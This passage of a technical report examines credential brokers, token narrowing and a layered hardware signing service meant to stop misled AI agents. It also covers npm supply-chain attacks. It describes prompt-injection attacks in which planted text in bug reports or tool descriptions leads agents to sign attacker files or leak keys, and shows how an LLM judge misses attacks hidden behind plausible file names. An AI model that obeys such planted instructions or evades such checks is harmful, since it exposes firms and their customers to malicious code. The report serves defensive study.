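| What the agent holds | A session token for the broker | A real credential for seconds or minutes | The permanent credential, until the service cancels it |
| What a thief could use | The broker, within its rules | Everything in the token's scope until it expires | Everything the key allows, indefinitely if cancellation fails |
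| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One extra request per token | None |
| Compatibility | Any service, but the broker must understand each one's request format | Only services that issue short-lived tokens | Any service, in principle |
| What the broker can check | Every call and every answer | The request for the token | The request for the key |

Only the proxy lets an agent use a secret without holding one at all. In the design Hartman recommends, the agent briefly holds a real credential.

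The last row of the table matters most for misuse. A broker that issues a repository token receives only the initial request. If the agent then uses the token to delete branches, the broker can detect this only from the repository's own logs. A proxy receives each deletion request before the repository does and can refuse it. Hartman presents the proxy mainly as a way to isolate credentials, but being able to refuse individual calls is at least as good a reason to use one.

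Revocation requires a service that lets a program create and delete keys, because the broker has to cancel the key automatically and get a new one for the next task. Hartman's claim that it works with any service is therefore too broad. A service that meets this requirement would need little more to issue short-lived tokens.

None of this is a standard. Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) drafts expire after six months, and Hartman's reached its expiry date on 30 September 2026. In late August the IETF's tracking page listed one version of the draft and no working group, and no later version seems to have followed. A firm that adopts the draft's message formats should not expect other companies' products to support them, though expiry doesn't affect whether the designs work.

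Another draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), describes how to combine existing identity and login standards for agents. Staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta helped write it. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

### One request for the repository

Suppose the accounting firm runs a broker that mints tokens. Its coding agent has fixed the bug and wants to open a pull request.

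The broker must first identify the program making the request. A password would be one more secret to steal, so workload identity relies on the platform that runs the program to confirm its identity. Hartman uses SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. SPIRE checks the machine, then the process running on it, and issues a short-lived certificate or signed token (one hour by default). The name in that credential identifies the user and the session, so the firm can tell this bug fix from yesterday's documentation job.

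The agent then fills in a structured request with the service (GitHub), the action (open a pull request), the resource (the accounting repository), a description of the task, the permissions it wants and how long it needs them (say, 60 seconds). It signs the request and sends it over an encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identity.

The deciding component compares the request with the firm's rules and the agent's past behaviour. If the agent has also asked for permission to administer the repository, the component can refuse that permission and approve the rest. It can also pass a riskier request to a person. It signs its decision, which states the exact permissions and lifetime, and sends it to the dispensing component.

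The dispensing component accepts only signed decisions. It fetches the firm's permanent GitHub credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a token for this one repository, and wipes the credential from its memory. The agent receives the token and opens the pull request. The token stops working after 60 seconds, and the agent cannot renew it. To get another, the agent has to prove its identity and ask again. Each step adds an entry to a log that neither component can alter.

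The broker can narrow the token only as far as the service's token system allows. If the smallest available permission covers both proposing changes and deleting branches, the token will cover both, even if the firm's rules permit only one.

The identity check establishes only which program is asking, so a misled agent still passes it. Kasselman and colleagues define the agent as the program around the model, give that program the credentials, and forbid the model any access to them. They also reject permanent API keys as a form of identity, because such keys are hard to replace and don't show who is using them. Separating the model from the credentials is harder for a coding agent, because its model can run commands on the machine. Unless the firm isolates those commands, one of them may be able to read the program's credentials.

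### Why one component decides and another dispenses

The two components face different dangers. The deciding component has to read what the agent sends, and an attacker may have shaped every field. Hartman's draft lists crafted values that corrupt rule evaluation as a threat. To prevent this, it requires the component to sort the fields into fixed types before evaluating anything, and never to paste text from the agent into a rule.

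The dispensing component is dangerous for another reason. It briefly holds a real credential each time it mints a token, and Hartman accepts that no precaution can remove this risk. If one program did both jobs, the same process would handle the attacker's text and the firm's permanent keys.

The rules also have to ignore the agent's stated reason, since an attacker could otherwise keep adjusting it until the broker approved the request. When a request goes to a person, however, the approver sees the reason beside it and may be persuaded by it. Hartman's conclusion that leaving the reason out of the decision removes this threat completely is therefore slightly too strong.

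Because the broker ignores the reason for a request, it will give the same answer to an agent trying to submit the bug fix and an agent following an instruction planted in the bug report if both ask for the same permission on the same repository. To tell them apart, the broker would need information about the task that the agent could not have written.

In *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), the user's software signs every message to the agent, and each tool call must refer to the latest signed message. The broker runs on a separate machine and looks up what that user may do. A stranger's text gains no authority by claiming to come from the repository's owner. But if the owner asks the agent to read a bug report that contains malicious instructions, the agent's next calls carry the owner's authority, and Kodathala acknowledges that the signature does not stop them.

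### Tying a token to a key

A minted token is a bearer token unless something ties it to the agent. Hartman uses a method that Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out as an internet standard. The agent's program creates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The server that issues the token records which public key belongs to it. With every later call, the program sends the token and a fresh proof:

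proof = Sign(private key, [method, address, time, unique number, *H*(token)])

The method is the type of operation, such as reading or creating something, and the address identifies the resource. The service checks the signature against the recorded public key. It also checks that the method and address match the call, that the proof is recent, and that the digest *H*(token) matches the token it received. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce a proof. A copied proof works only for one method and address, and only for a short time. To guard against proofs that an attacker prepared in advance, the service can require each proof to contain a value it has just chosen.

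The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so a proof for opening a pull request is equally valid whether the pull request contains the bug fix or an attacker's code. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to stop anyone altering the body in transit, but that doesn't help if the body was already wrong when the agent sent it. They also exclude attacks by code running inside the legitimate program, since such code can use the private key to make valid proofs.

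For services that do not accept proofs of this kind, Hartman's broker uses a proxy, which checks the proof itself and adds the real credential before forwarding the call. A firm that chooses minted tokens may therefore still have to run a proxy for part of its traffic.

### Passing a grant to another agent

An agent often hands part of a job to another agent. In the release task, the coding agent might ask a helper to update the documentation. If it gave the helper its own token, the helper could do everything the coding agent could.

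*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, offers a way round this by letting a program present one token to a server and receive a different one. Descope, which sells identity software, says the result depends on what the program sends. If it sends only the user's token, the new token lets the holder pass as the user. If it also sends a token for the helper, the new one can name both, so a service can see that the helper is acting for that user.

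The standards leave much of the detail open. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that token exchange has a field for recording who acts for whom, but that no specification defines a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a dedicated protocol. Both documents are proposals by individuals.

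Kasselman and colleagues recommend another kind of exchange inside a service. When the agent's call arrives, the service swaps the agent's token for one tied to a single transaction and its details, such as the amount. A thief who finds this token in a log cannot use it for another transaction or change the amount. But the details come from the agent's call, so if a misled agent asks for the wrong amount, the token will be tied to that amount.

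Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, put narrowing, key-binding and short lifetimes into one small broker. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask how much the agent can still do. The broker turns the user's grant into a signed token that lists the permitted actions. When an agent passes work on, the broker issues the next agent a new token, whose list can only be the same or shorter:

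*G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₀

Here *G*₀ is the user's grant, *G*₁ what the coding agent receives and *G*₂ what the helper receives. The user might allow reading the repository and proposing changes, and the coding agent might pass on only the right to read the documentation folder. Each token names the one program that may use it. If a planted instruction leads the helper to attempt a change to the source code, the broker doesn't have to detect the attack to refuse, because the action is not on the helper's list.

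For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a set-up without a broker, in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what is allowed. They tested it and the broker against four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent seeking extra permissions and a compromised helper. All four succeeded only without the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

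They then simulated 2,000 cases of delegation in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A captured helper could perform all 8,100 with the shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, and each token exchange took about 5.4 microseconds.

Most of these results follow from the design. A correct signature check rejects almost every random forgery, so the 200,000 rejections mainly show that the code has no major fault. The 1.5 is the average number of actions that the simulated tasks granted. Dantuluri and Sundi rightly put more weight on this number staying the same however large the surrounding system grows. The tests did not use a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the code.

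The broker can block a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something outside the grant. It checks the token's signature, holder and conditions, so it has no grounds to refuse an unwanted call that passes those checks. In the release task, the attacker may want exactly what the grant allows, which is a change to the accounting software. A stolen token still worked when the thief could present the victim's identity, so the protection against theft is no stronger than the identity system.

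Common tools also rarely narrow grants. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular kits for building agents. None has a built-in limit on what a hijacked agent can do with its tools. Dantuluri and Sundi also read the authorisation rules of MCP, which restrict each token to one server but do not require a narrower grant at each handover. Many MCP servers fall short even of those rules. They cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which over 40% offered tools without any login. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard token system, and found at least one flaw in every one.

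### Checking the call itself

A proxy can examine each call as well as the identity and the grant, as Jin and colleagues' local broker, CapSeal, does. The agent first asks for permission to make a particular kind of call. If the rules allow it, the broker returns a handle, which is a reference that works only within that session.

When the agent uses the handle, the broker confirms that the session is active, that the handle has not expired, that the message does not repeat an earlier one and that the agent is within its quota. It then examines the call in order:

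1. The method, the host (which server) and the path (which resource on that server) must match the permission.
2. The request must be under a size limit, and its headers, the labelled lines that precede the content, must be on an approved list. The broker rejects any call in which the agent supplies its own login header.
3. The body must fit a schema, which is a description of the fields the service expects and the type of value in each.

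The broker adds the key and sends the call only after these checks. It also removes credentials from the answer, in case the service repeats them.

For the pull request, the firm would permit one HTTP method, GitHub's host, and the path for the accounting repository's pull requests. The broker would then reject an attempt to delete the repository because of its method, and a request to a different repository because of its path. But a pull request containing an attacker's code has the same method, host and path as a legitimate one, so the broker would allow it.

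CapSeal is stricter with SSH, the usual way to log in to another machine. Its broker runs the remote command itself, because a forwarding socket would hide the key from the agent but still let the agent log in wherever the key works. The permission fixes the machine, the user, the beginning of the command and the number of arguments. The broker also checks the machine's own key to confirm that it has reached the right machine.

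Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used scripted sessions with fixed prompts.

| Share of trials | Two direct set-ups | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked over HTTP | 100% | 0% |
| SSH secret leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised call succeeded, HTTP or SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed, HTTP or SSH | 100% | 100% |

The fall in HTTP leakage from 100% to 0% is believable and unsurprising, since an agent cannot reveal a key it never had. The result for unauthorised calls does not show whether CapSeal prevents misuse, because the scripts' attempts to reach forbidden hosts and run forbidden commands failed even without it. CapSeal's checks on host and path may well work, but finding out would require repeating the test with a comparison set-up in which the forbidden calls succeed.

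CapSeal added very little delay. Over 500 trials of each, the median HTTP call took 0.160 milliseconds directly and 0.309 through the broker, a difference of 0.149. The broker added 0.208 milliseconds to SSH commands, which took about 7.5 without it. The test servers were local, so these figures exclude the time needed to reach a broker elsewhere on a network. Hartman's rating of the proxy's delay as high may be fair for a distant or overloaded broker. But an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Kodathala measured model calls of between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, and even the shortest is about 7,400 times as long as the 0.149 milliseconds added to an HTTP call.

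### The vault experiment

Kenney and colleagues, who all work for Corvic AI, tested the company's commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to calls that go to that connector's own address.

The team ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. One used a GitHub connector and the other used a connector for FRED, a US economic-data service. The two experiments had 16 scored probes in total, and the team set the expected result of each beforehand.

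One probe confirmed that the vault could log in. GitHub accepted a call and recognised the account, although the code had supplied no credential. Other probes searched for credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and in 12 places where programs usually keep them. The team also sent calls to three public services that repeat back whatever they receive, and to an unrelated API that requires a login. No credential was found, and all 16 probes gave the expected result.

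The FRED connector did not work because it was set up to send its key in a header. FRED requires the key in the web address, so it rejected the call. The team scored this as a functional fault, separately from the security probes. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that a firm can store a key safely and still misconfigure the connector that uses it.

Sixteen probes by the product's own maker show only that it works as intended in one configuration. Kenney and colleagues say that the sample is small and list what they did not verify, including encryption, the separation between customers and the completeness of the logs. They did not run an attack on a live model or try a forbidden operation on a permitted service. The successful GitHub call only read the account's details. The experiment therefore supports the claim about theft but, like CapSeal's, does not test misuse.

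On a risk scale that runs up to 25, the team judged that the vault cuts the risk posed by a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. They lowered the rating for a connector with excessive rights only from 20 to 15, because a credential that can delete a repository can still do so when it comes from the vault.

### What the policy has to specify

To prevent misuse, a broker needs rules that closely describe the permitted operation, but many rules are much coarser. The proxy in *Caging the Agents*, designed for nine healthcare agents, limits the destination, frequency and size of each agent's calls. These limits help against bulk data theft. They would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which was one short call to the company's regular cloud provider.

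Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, method, path, format and volume of each call, which customer's data it touches and what the user is entitled to do. They want a fixed checkpoint outside the model to do this. For the accounting firm's pull request, the rules might look like this:

| What the policy fixes | Rule for the pull request |
|---|---|
| The person the agent is acting for | The developer who assigned the bug, confirmed by something the agent cannot write |
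| Operation and resource | Open a pull request on the accounting repository |
| Values in the request | From a branch the agent created, into the development branch |
| Volume | Five a day |
| What comes back | The pull request's number and status, with any credentials removed |
| What the agent may pass on | Permission to read the documentation folder |
| Everything else | Refuse, or ask a person |

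Some evidence supports the first row. Kodathala reconstructed nine cases in which people had manipulated agents or made them run out of control, and tested different sets of rules on them. Rules that checked the contents of calls blocked four. Rules that also checked the user's verified identity blocked all nine, because in the other five someone was posing as the owner and using tools the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala wrote the simpler rule set as a stand-in for a rival design, so the comparison measures the value of the identity check and does not rank the products.

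Rules about the values in a call can stop a misled agent even when it has the right user's authority. Kodathala tested this on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on agents, with a rule that money could go only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf, including payments and two password changes. Attacks also failed in every run without a defence, so the overall success rate shows no benefit from the gateway. The blocked calls are better evidence, though there are few of them.

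The same rule blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The accounting firm would have this problem when a fix needed a change in a second repository. The agent would have to stop until someone widened the rule, and a firm tired of the interruptions might widen it too far.

A broker's design limits which of these rules it can enforce. A minted token can include a rule about values only if the service's token system supports it, and the broker cannot count the calls the agent makes with the token. A firm that needs to restrict values or count calls should send the calls those rules cover through a proxy, even if the service offers short-lived tokens. Tokens are adequate when the firm can undo the worst call they allow.

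Even the full set of rules does not cover the content of the fix. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction could put harmful code on a permitted branch and open a permitted pull request, well within its quota. The firm can accept this risk for a pull request because a programmer reviews the change before it goes further. But customers' computers install a signed release without another review, so the firm needs to check the content before it signs.

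## How can a signing service refuse a request its operator did not intend?

An HSM cannot check whether the operator intended a request, because it signs whatever arrives through a valid session. Other software has to check the request before it reaches the HSM.

Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, measured how much protection a hardware security module (HSM) gives on its own. In 108 trials, they asked agents to sign one document and planted instructions to sign a different one. The key stayed behind a standard HSM interface, and every other check was off. The agents got the attacker's file signed in 18 trials (17%). The device was a software imitation of an HSM, but a real one would have signed the same requests.

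### Five layers

Sambrook and Sovio's design puts four layers of checks in front of the hardware, which is the fifth layer.

The first layer is a register of agents. The operator adds each agent in advance, recording a public key that identifies it and the maximum permissions it can ever have. A program that is not on the register cannot open a session.

The second layer gives each turn of the conversation its own session. The agent and the service agree on a fresh encryption key, and the service issues a token that records the agent's identity, permitted actions and signature quota, an expiry time, and the exact words of the user's request. The service stores those words before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent cannot change them afterwards. In the main tests, a session allowed 15 signatures and lasted 300 seconds. Sambrook and Sovio tried 80 times to defeat this layer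 directly, for example by replaying an old session or exceeding the quota, and failed every time.

The third layer applies fixed rules and uses no language model. It checks that the action is on the agent's list and that the session has signatures left. If the operator registered a payload commitment (a fingerprint of the exact content to be signed) before the agent read any untrusted material, the layer checks that the file matches it. It also tags any session in which the agent has fetched a web page.

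In the fourth layer, a second language model acts as a judge. It compares the user's stored request with the agent's proposed action and returns "approve", "block" or "unsure". If it returns "block", the service refuses. Otherwise, the service refers the decision to a person if the judge returned "unsure", the session carries the tag or the operator has registered no fingerprint. If nobody answers in time, the service refuses.

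Only requests that pass all of this reach the fifth layer, where the hardware signs.

The agent can list keys, read files, fetch pages and request signatures. It cannot call the tools that store the user's request, register a fingerprint or approve a waiting signature. Only the operator's software can call those, so a planted instruction cannot lead the agent to approve its own request.

### A patch that the firm has already approved

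Suppose a programmer at the accounting firm has finished and reviewed the patch, and the agent only has to apply it and get it signed. Before the agent starts, the firm's software computes the SHA-256 digest of the approved content *m* and registers it:

*h* = *H*(*m*)

When the agent later submits some content *m*′, the service computes its digest too, and continues only if

*H*(*m*′) = *h*

If a planted line in the bug report leads the agent to submit different code, the digests differ and the service refuses in under a millisecond. An attacker would need different code with the same digest to get past the check, and no publicly known method can produce that for SHA-256.

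A registered digest works regardless of how the agent went wrong. Sambrook and Sovio also hid instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools, as a malicious tool server could. With the defense layers off, gpt-oss-120b got the attacker's file signed in all nine trials and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in eight of nine. With a registered digest, neither model got it signed in any trial.

The service holds one approved digest at a time, and each new one replaces the last. If it held a list, a misled agent could submit one approved contract when the firm meant another, although a list would be more convenient for a firm with ten contracts to sign.

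One rule seems stricter than necessary. If the agent has fetched a web page, the service requires a person's approval even when a matching digest shows that the page hasn't changed the content the firm approved.

Contracts suit this method better than code, because the final text of a contract normally exists before anyone signs it. A git commit contains a timestamp and the identifier of the previous commit, and neither is known in advance. The prototype therefore signs the state of the source files together with the commit message. This makes the digest predictable, but git cannot verify the signature without further engineering. The digest also covers every file in the project, so if a colleague's unrelated change reaches the agent's copy first, the service will refuse the approved patch.

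Sambrook and Sovio see a wider principle here: fixing an action's effect before the agent reads anything that could mislead it, then checking that effect and ignoring the agent's explanation. They suggest that a payment's amount and recipient could be fixed in the same way.

### A patch that the agent has yet to write

In the original release task, the agent has to write the patch itself, so the firm has nothing to register. When the agent requests a signature, the session is valid, the action is on the list and the quota is not used up, so the request passes the fixed rules. Unless the judge then answers "block", the service asks a person, because there is no digest.

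The firm could still register something less exact, such as a plan. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype that ties an authorisation to the digest of a plan, so that nobody can reuse it for a different plan. But the prototype does not check that the agent's later actions follow the plan. A plan to fix invoice rounding and publish the result would fit both a sound patch and one with a hidden flaw.

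A better option is to turn this case into the previous one. The agent writes the patch in one session and stops. A programmer reviews it as they would a colleague's work, the firm registers its digest, and a new session submits exactly that content for signing. Both options need a person, but this one lets them read the code at their own pace instead of answering a prompt that will expire.

Sambrook and Sovio use the coding agent as their running example, but their attack trials mostly involved signing a contract or processing an inbox. The agent had no tool for writing files. This matters because the tag on sessions that have fetched outside content does not follow text into a saved file. They consider the gap closed as long as the agent cannot write files, but a coding agent has to write them. A firm would need to extend the tag to files, which Sambrook and Sovio leave to future work, or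 keep the rule that a person approves every signature without a digest.

### What the judge can and cannot see

The judge receives the user's request, the name of the tool, the key, the file's name and size, the first part of the file's digest and the tag, but not the file's contents. Sambrook and Sovio withheld the contents so that text planted in a document could not mislead the judge as well. However, the agent chooses the file name, and an attacker can influence that choice.

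To find out what the judge contributes, they switched off the digest check and the human approval and varied the name of the attacker's file.

| Name of the attacker's file | Attacks that succeeded with no checks | Attacks that succeeded with only the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a suspicious word such as "leak" | 78% | 0% |
| Neutral, and unrelated to the expected document | 90% | 0% |
| Looks like a later version of the expected document | 75% | 73% |
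| Neutral, but the user had not named a document | 63% | 67% |

The first three rows cover 60 trials each across two models, and the last covers 30 trials with one model. The first row is weak evidence, because the judge's instructions told it to block names containing such words. The second row shows that the judge can notice when a file is not the one the user asked for, but it blocked no requests in the 60 trials where the name was plausible.

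The judge was a small model running on a local graphics card. A larger one might do better in other respects, but it would have the same problem with the third row, because an honest second version of a contract has the same kind of name as a dishonest one, and file size does not tell them apart. A judge that read the patch itself could compare it with the bug report, but the attacker could then write text aimed at the judge. Sambrook and Sovio did not test this. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a similar judge, which also missed some actions that users had not authorised.

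Sambrook and Sovio keep the judge mainly to spare people interruptions. When the name was neutral and unrelated, the judge blocked all 60 attacks without human review. They say a firm can remove the judge without weakening any guarantee, but this is true only if the firm still sends requests without a digest to a person.

### What the zeros mean

The main experiment combined three ordinary signing tasks with four attacker goals and repeated each combination four times, for 48 trials per model. The attack text came from AgentDojo, and the models were gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Whether the layers were on or off, a prompt told the models to follow every instruction they met, so that any difference would come from the layers and not from the models' caution. In every trial with the layers on, the operator had registered a digest.

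| Attacker's goal | Succeeded with layers off | Succeeded with layers on | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different file signed | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 | The digest did not match |
| Get a file signed before the user's task | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 | The digest did not match |
| Read out the private key | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | No key file existed |
| All goals | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 | |

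When the goal was to read out the key, "layers off" meant an ordinary file server with a private key on disk. The fall from eight to zero therefore shows the value of moving the key into hardware, which nobody disputes.

Sambrook and Sovio give an upper bound of 2.6% for the overall success rate with the layers on. It comes from a standard formula for a 95% confidence interval when nothing has been observed in *n* trials:

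upper bound = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84) = 3.84 / 147.84 ≈ 2.6%

This formula assumes the trials were random, independent draws, but they were not. They covered 36 combinations of model, task and goal, each run four times with the models' randomness set to the minimum. With *n* = 36, the bound would be 9.6%.

Neither figure matters much for the digest check, because its outcome does not depend on chance. A file with the wrong digest would fail a 145th trial just as it failed the others. Other things could still go wrong that the trials did not cover. The service might have a bug, the operator might register the wrong digest, or the programmer might have approved a flawed patch, which the service would then sign every time.

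The layers did not interfere with legitimate work. The models completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted, counting runs with the layers on and off. In four further runs, gpt-oss-120b stopped before requesting a signature, and it did so equally often without the layers.

The zeros in the trials without a digest have a different explanation. In these trials, the user asked the agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. With the layers off, attacks using a neutral file name succeeded in 87% of trials with gpt-oss-120b and in all 30 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the layers on, none succeeded. The judge had approved every request it saw, so the protection came entirely from the rule that a person must confirm. The trials included no person to do so, so the 132 requests timed out and the service refused them.

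In the matching test of legitimate inbox work, the test software approved the waiting requests automatically. The experiment therefore supplied the right answer in both cases, refusing the attacks and approving the legitimate requests, so it did not test whether a reviewer could tell them apart. If a real reviewer had wrongly approved one in ten of the 132 requests, the service would have signed about 13 of the attacker's files. A reviewer who sees many such requests may do worse. The result does show that the service waits for an answer and refuses to sign when none comes.

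A much simpler design would keep the key in hardware and ask a person to approve every signature. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that, without a digest, their design adds little to this except a judge that blocks some requests before they reach the person. The extra complexity is worthwhile when a digest exists, because the firm can then sign without interrupting anyone. All the experiments together cost less than $4 in model use, so repeating the inbox trials with real reviewers would mainly require the reviewers' time.

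### Relying on the model to refuse

Sambrook and Sovio ran the same attacks on a fourth model, Minimax-M27, but left it out of the main result. With the layers off, only one of the 48 attacks on it succeeded, even though the prompt told it to follow every instruction. Leaving it out makes sense for their purpose, since a check is tested only when the model sends the bad request. But doing so raises the attack success rate for the unprotected set-up from 14% (27 of 192) to 18%.

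A firm might conclude that it should simply choose a model like this one. One success in 48 is a small sample, however, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%. An attacker who can send the firm one bug report can also send a hundred. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 48, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (47/48)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist most of its variants. An attacker can also learn from failed attempts and change the wording, which raises the firm's risk.

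Resistance to one kind of attack also did not reliably predict resistance to another. Qwen2.5-72B got the wrong file signed in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key in 12 trials. DeepSeek-V4-Flash revealed the key in 6 of 12 trials and got the wrong file signed in 1 of 24. A firm that tested candidates only on attempts to steal the key would have picked Qwen2.5-72B, the worst of the three at signing the right file.

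Sambrook and Sovio add that resistance can change with the model's version and even with the company that hosts it. Their evidence on hosting is weak. Attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 21.7% of the time in an earlier run on a different service and 14.6% in the main run, but a gap of that size could be chance. The claim about versions needs no experiment, since a supplier can replace a model without asking the firm. The digest check works equally well with a model that is easily fooled, but a cautious model is still worth having because it sends fewer bad requests to the people who have to judge them.

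### Delays

A single request took about 10 milliseconds with the fixed checks and the software key store, and about 1.07 seconds with the judge added. With the keys in a TPM, a security chip found in many computers, a request took about 0.35 seconds without the judge and 1.4 seconds with it. These delays would not matter to a firm that signs one release a week.

The judge and the TPM chip both become bottlenecks when many agents sign at once. In a separate load test with 20 agents, the average request took 0.17 seconds under the fixed checks and 23.6 seconds with the judge, because one local model handled the requests one at a time. The TPM took an average of 31 seconds even without the judge, and 67 of 100 requests failed, nearly all because the session expired before the chip finished. These failures blocked legitimate signatures and let no bad ones through. Still, a firm whose releases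 keep failing will be tempted to loosen the limits, so it should measure its signing load in its busiest hour before setting them.

### What a signature on an agent's work proves

Some agents already sign their own work. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the company's coding agent now signs every commit, which GitHub marks as "Verified". The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but the commit would carry the same mark if the agent had followed an instruction planted in a bug report.

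As a side effect of the change, the agent can now work in repositories that accept only signed commits, which it was previously blocked from entirely. A firm that relied on the signing requirement to keep agents' code out of a repository needs a different rule.

According to *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), GitHub also names the person who gave the agent the task as co-author of each commit, and links the commit to a log of the agent's session. These records help a reviewer find out why the agent made a change, but only after the commit is signed.

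### Build systems that vouched for malicious software

Build servers face the same problem as agents, because anyone who gets malicious code into the build can obtain a genuine signature for it. In May 2026 this happened to TanStack, a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries.

OSV's advisory on the attack, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), records that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. The malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys from any machine that installed an infected version. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of those.

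TanStack published to npm with short-lived tokens rather than a permanent password stored in its build system. GitHub gives each release job a token that confirms which project and job it belongs to, and npm accepts packages on that basis. The attacker obtained such a token because several checks were missing. One automated job ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the project's own privileges. That job shared stored files with the release job, so the outsider's code could tamper with files the release job would later use. The release job also left its token accessible to the code it was running.

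The malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of the build system and source that a package came from. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, explains that the record correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and GitHub's machines. A user who checked the record would have found no forgery and learned that the package came from TanStack's real release process. The record did not show that the package contained only TanStack's code, or that anyone at TanStack had decided to publish it.

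People disagree about which SLSA security level this provenance met. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a researcher who called it valid at Build Level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot tamper with one another and that code in a build cannot reach the signing identity. The project is defending its own standard, but it is right that a platform meeting those two requirements would have stopped this attack, which depended on breaking both.

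Such isolation would not have helped in several later cases, in which attackers put malicious code into the source itself. In June, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the packages' provenance was accurate. The same thing happened in August to keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, according to the SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.

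Microsoft (2026) describes a July attack on AsyncAPI, a set of tools for developers. The attacker changed the source code under the name of the project's automated account, though the records do not show how they got its credential. The normal release jobs then built and published five malicious versions in about 90 minutes, all with valid and accurate provenance. Someone had demonstrated a weakness in one of the project's automated jobs on 29 April, and a proposed fix was still awaiting review when an attacker exploited that job on 14 July.

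In September, an attacker used a maintainer's account to change the release process of a package for connecting agents to tools, so that it would publish without anyone's approval. As the security company CloudSEK put it, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

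### Checks before a release goes out

TanStack's response dealt mostly with how its attacker got in. Heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that the project removed the setting that let outsiders' code run with its privileges, switched off the shared caches and pinned every add-on in its build process to an exact version. These repairs are sensible, but they would not stop someone who had taken over a maintainer's account.

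Both release jobs that published the malicious versions failed because a test had caught a problem, yet the packages appeared on npm anyway. SLSA points to this as a warning sign that was available at the time. An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have shortened the exposure by hours, but it could not have prevented the first installations.

In November 2026, an attacker with stolen build credentials released a malicious version of Swarm Desktop, a program for a decentralised storage network. The program's built-in updater could offer that version to users within about 10 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). The maintainers withdrew it after about eight and a half hours and released a clean version, signed with a new certificate. Installing the clean version did not remove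 a backdoor that the malicious one had already left.

GitHub, which owns npm, now offers an earlier check. *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), published 11 days after the TanStack attack, describes a queue where a finished package waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A project can restrict its release job to adding packages to this queue, and npm then rejects the job's attempts to publish directly. Had TanStack used this restriction, the attacker could only have used the stolen token to add the 84 versions to the queue, where two unexpected releases of each of 42 packages would have been hard to miss. If an attacker has taken over a maintainer's GitHub account, the queue helps unless they also have the maintainer's npm login and second factor.

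The queue resembles the payload commitment in that the maintainer approves a finished package that the build system can no longer change. But with the queue, approval comes after the build, so a maintainer who approves the package without inspecting it will release whatever a hijacked build has produced.

The accounting firm has this gap too, because its release signature covers the finished program and not the patch. Registering the digest of an approved patch does not protect against a build machine that adds something to the program. SLSA recommends that independent parties build the same source on separate machines, so that anyone can compare the results. The firm could do this itself by building the reviewed source on a second, clean machine and registering the digest of that program. The signing service would then sign the main build system's file only if its digest matched.

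This requires the same source to produce exactly the same file every time, which often takes extra engineering, such as removing timestamps. An attacker would then have to corrupt both machines in the same way, or get malicious code past the programmer who reviews the patch.

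## How are payments limited when an agent can sign them?

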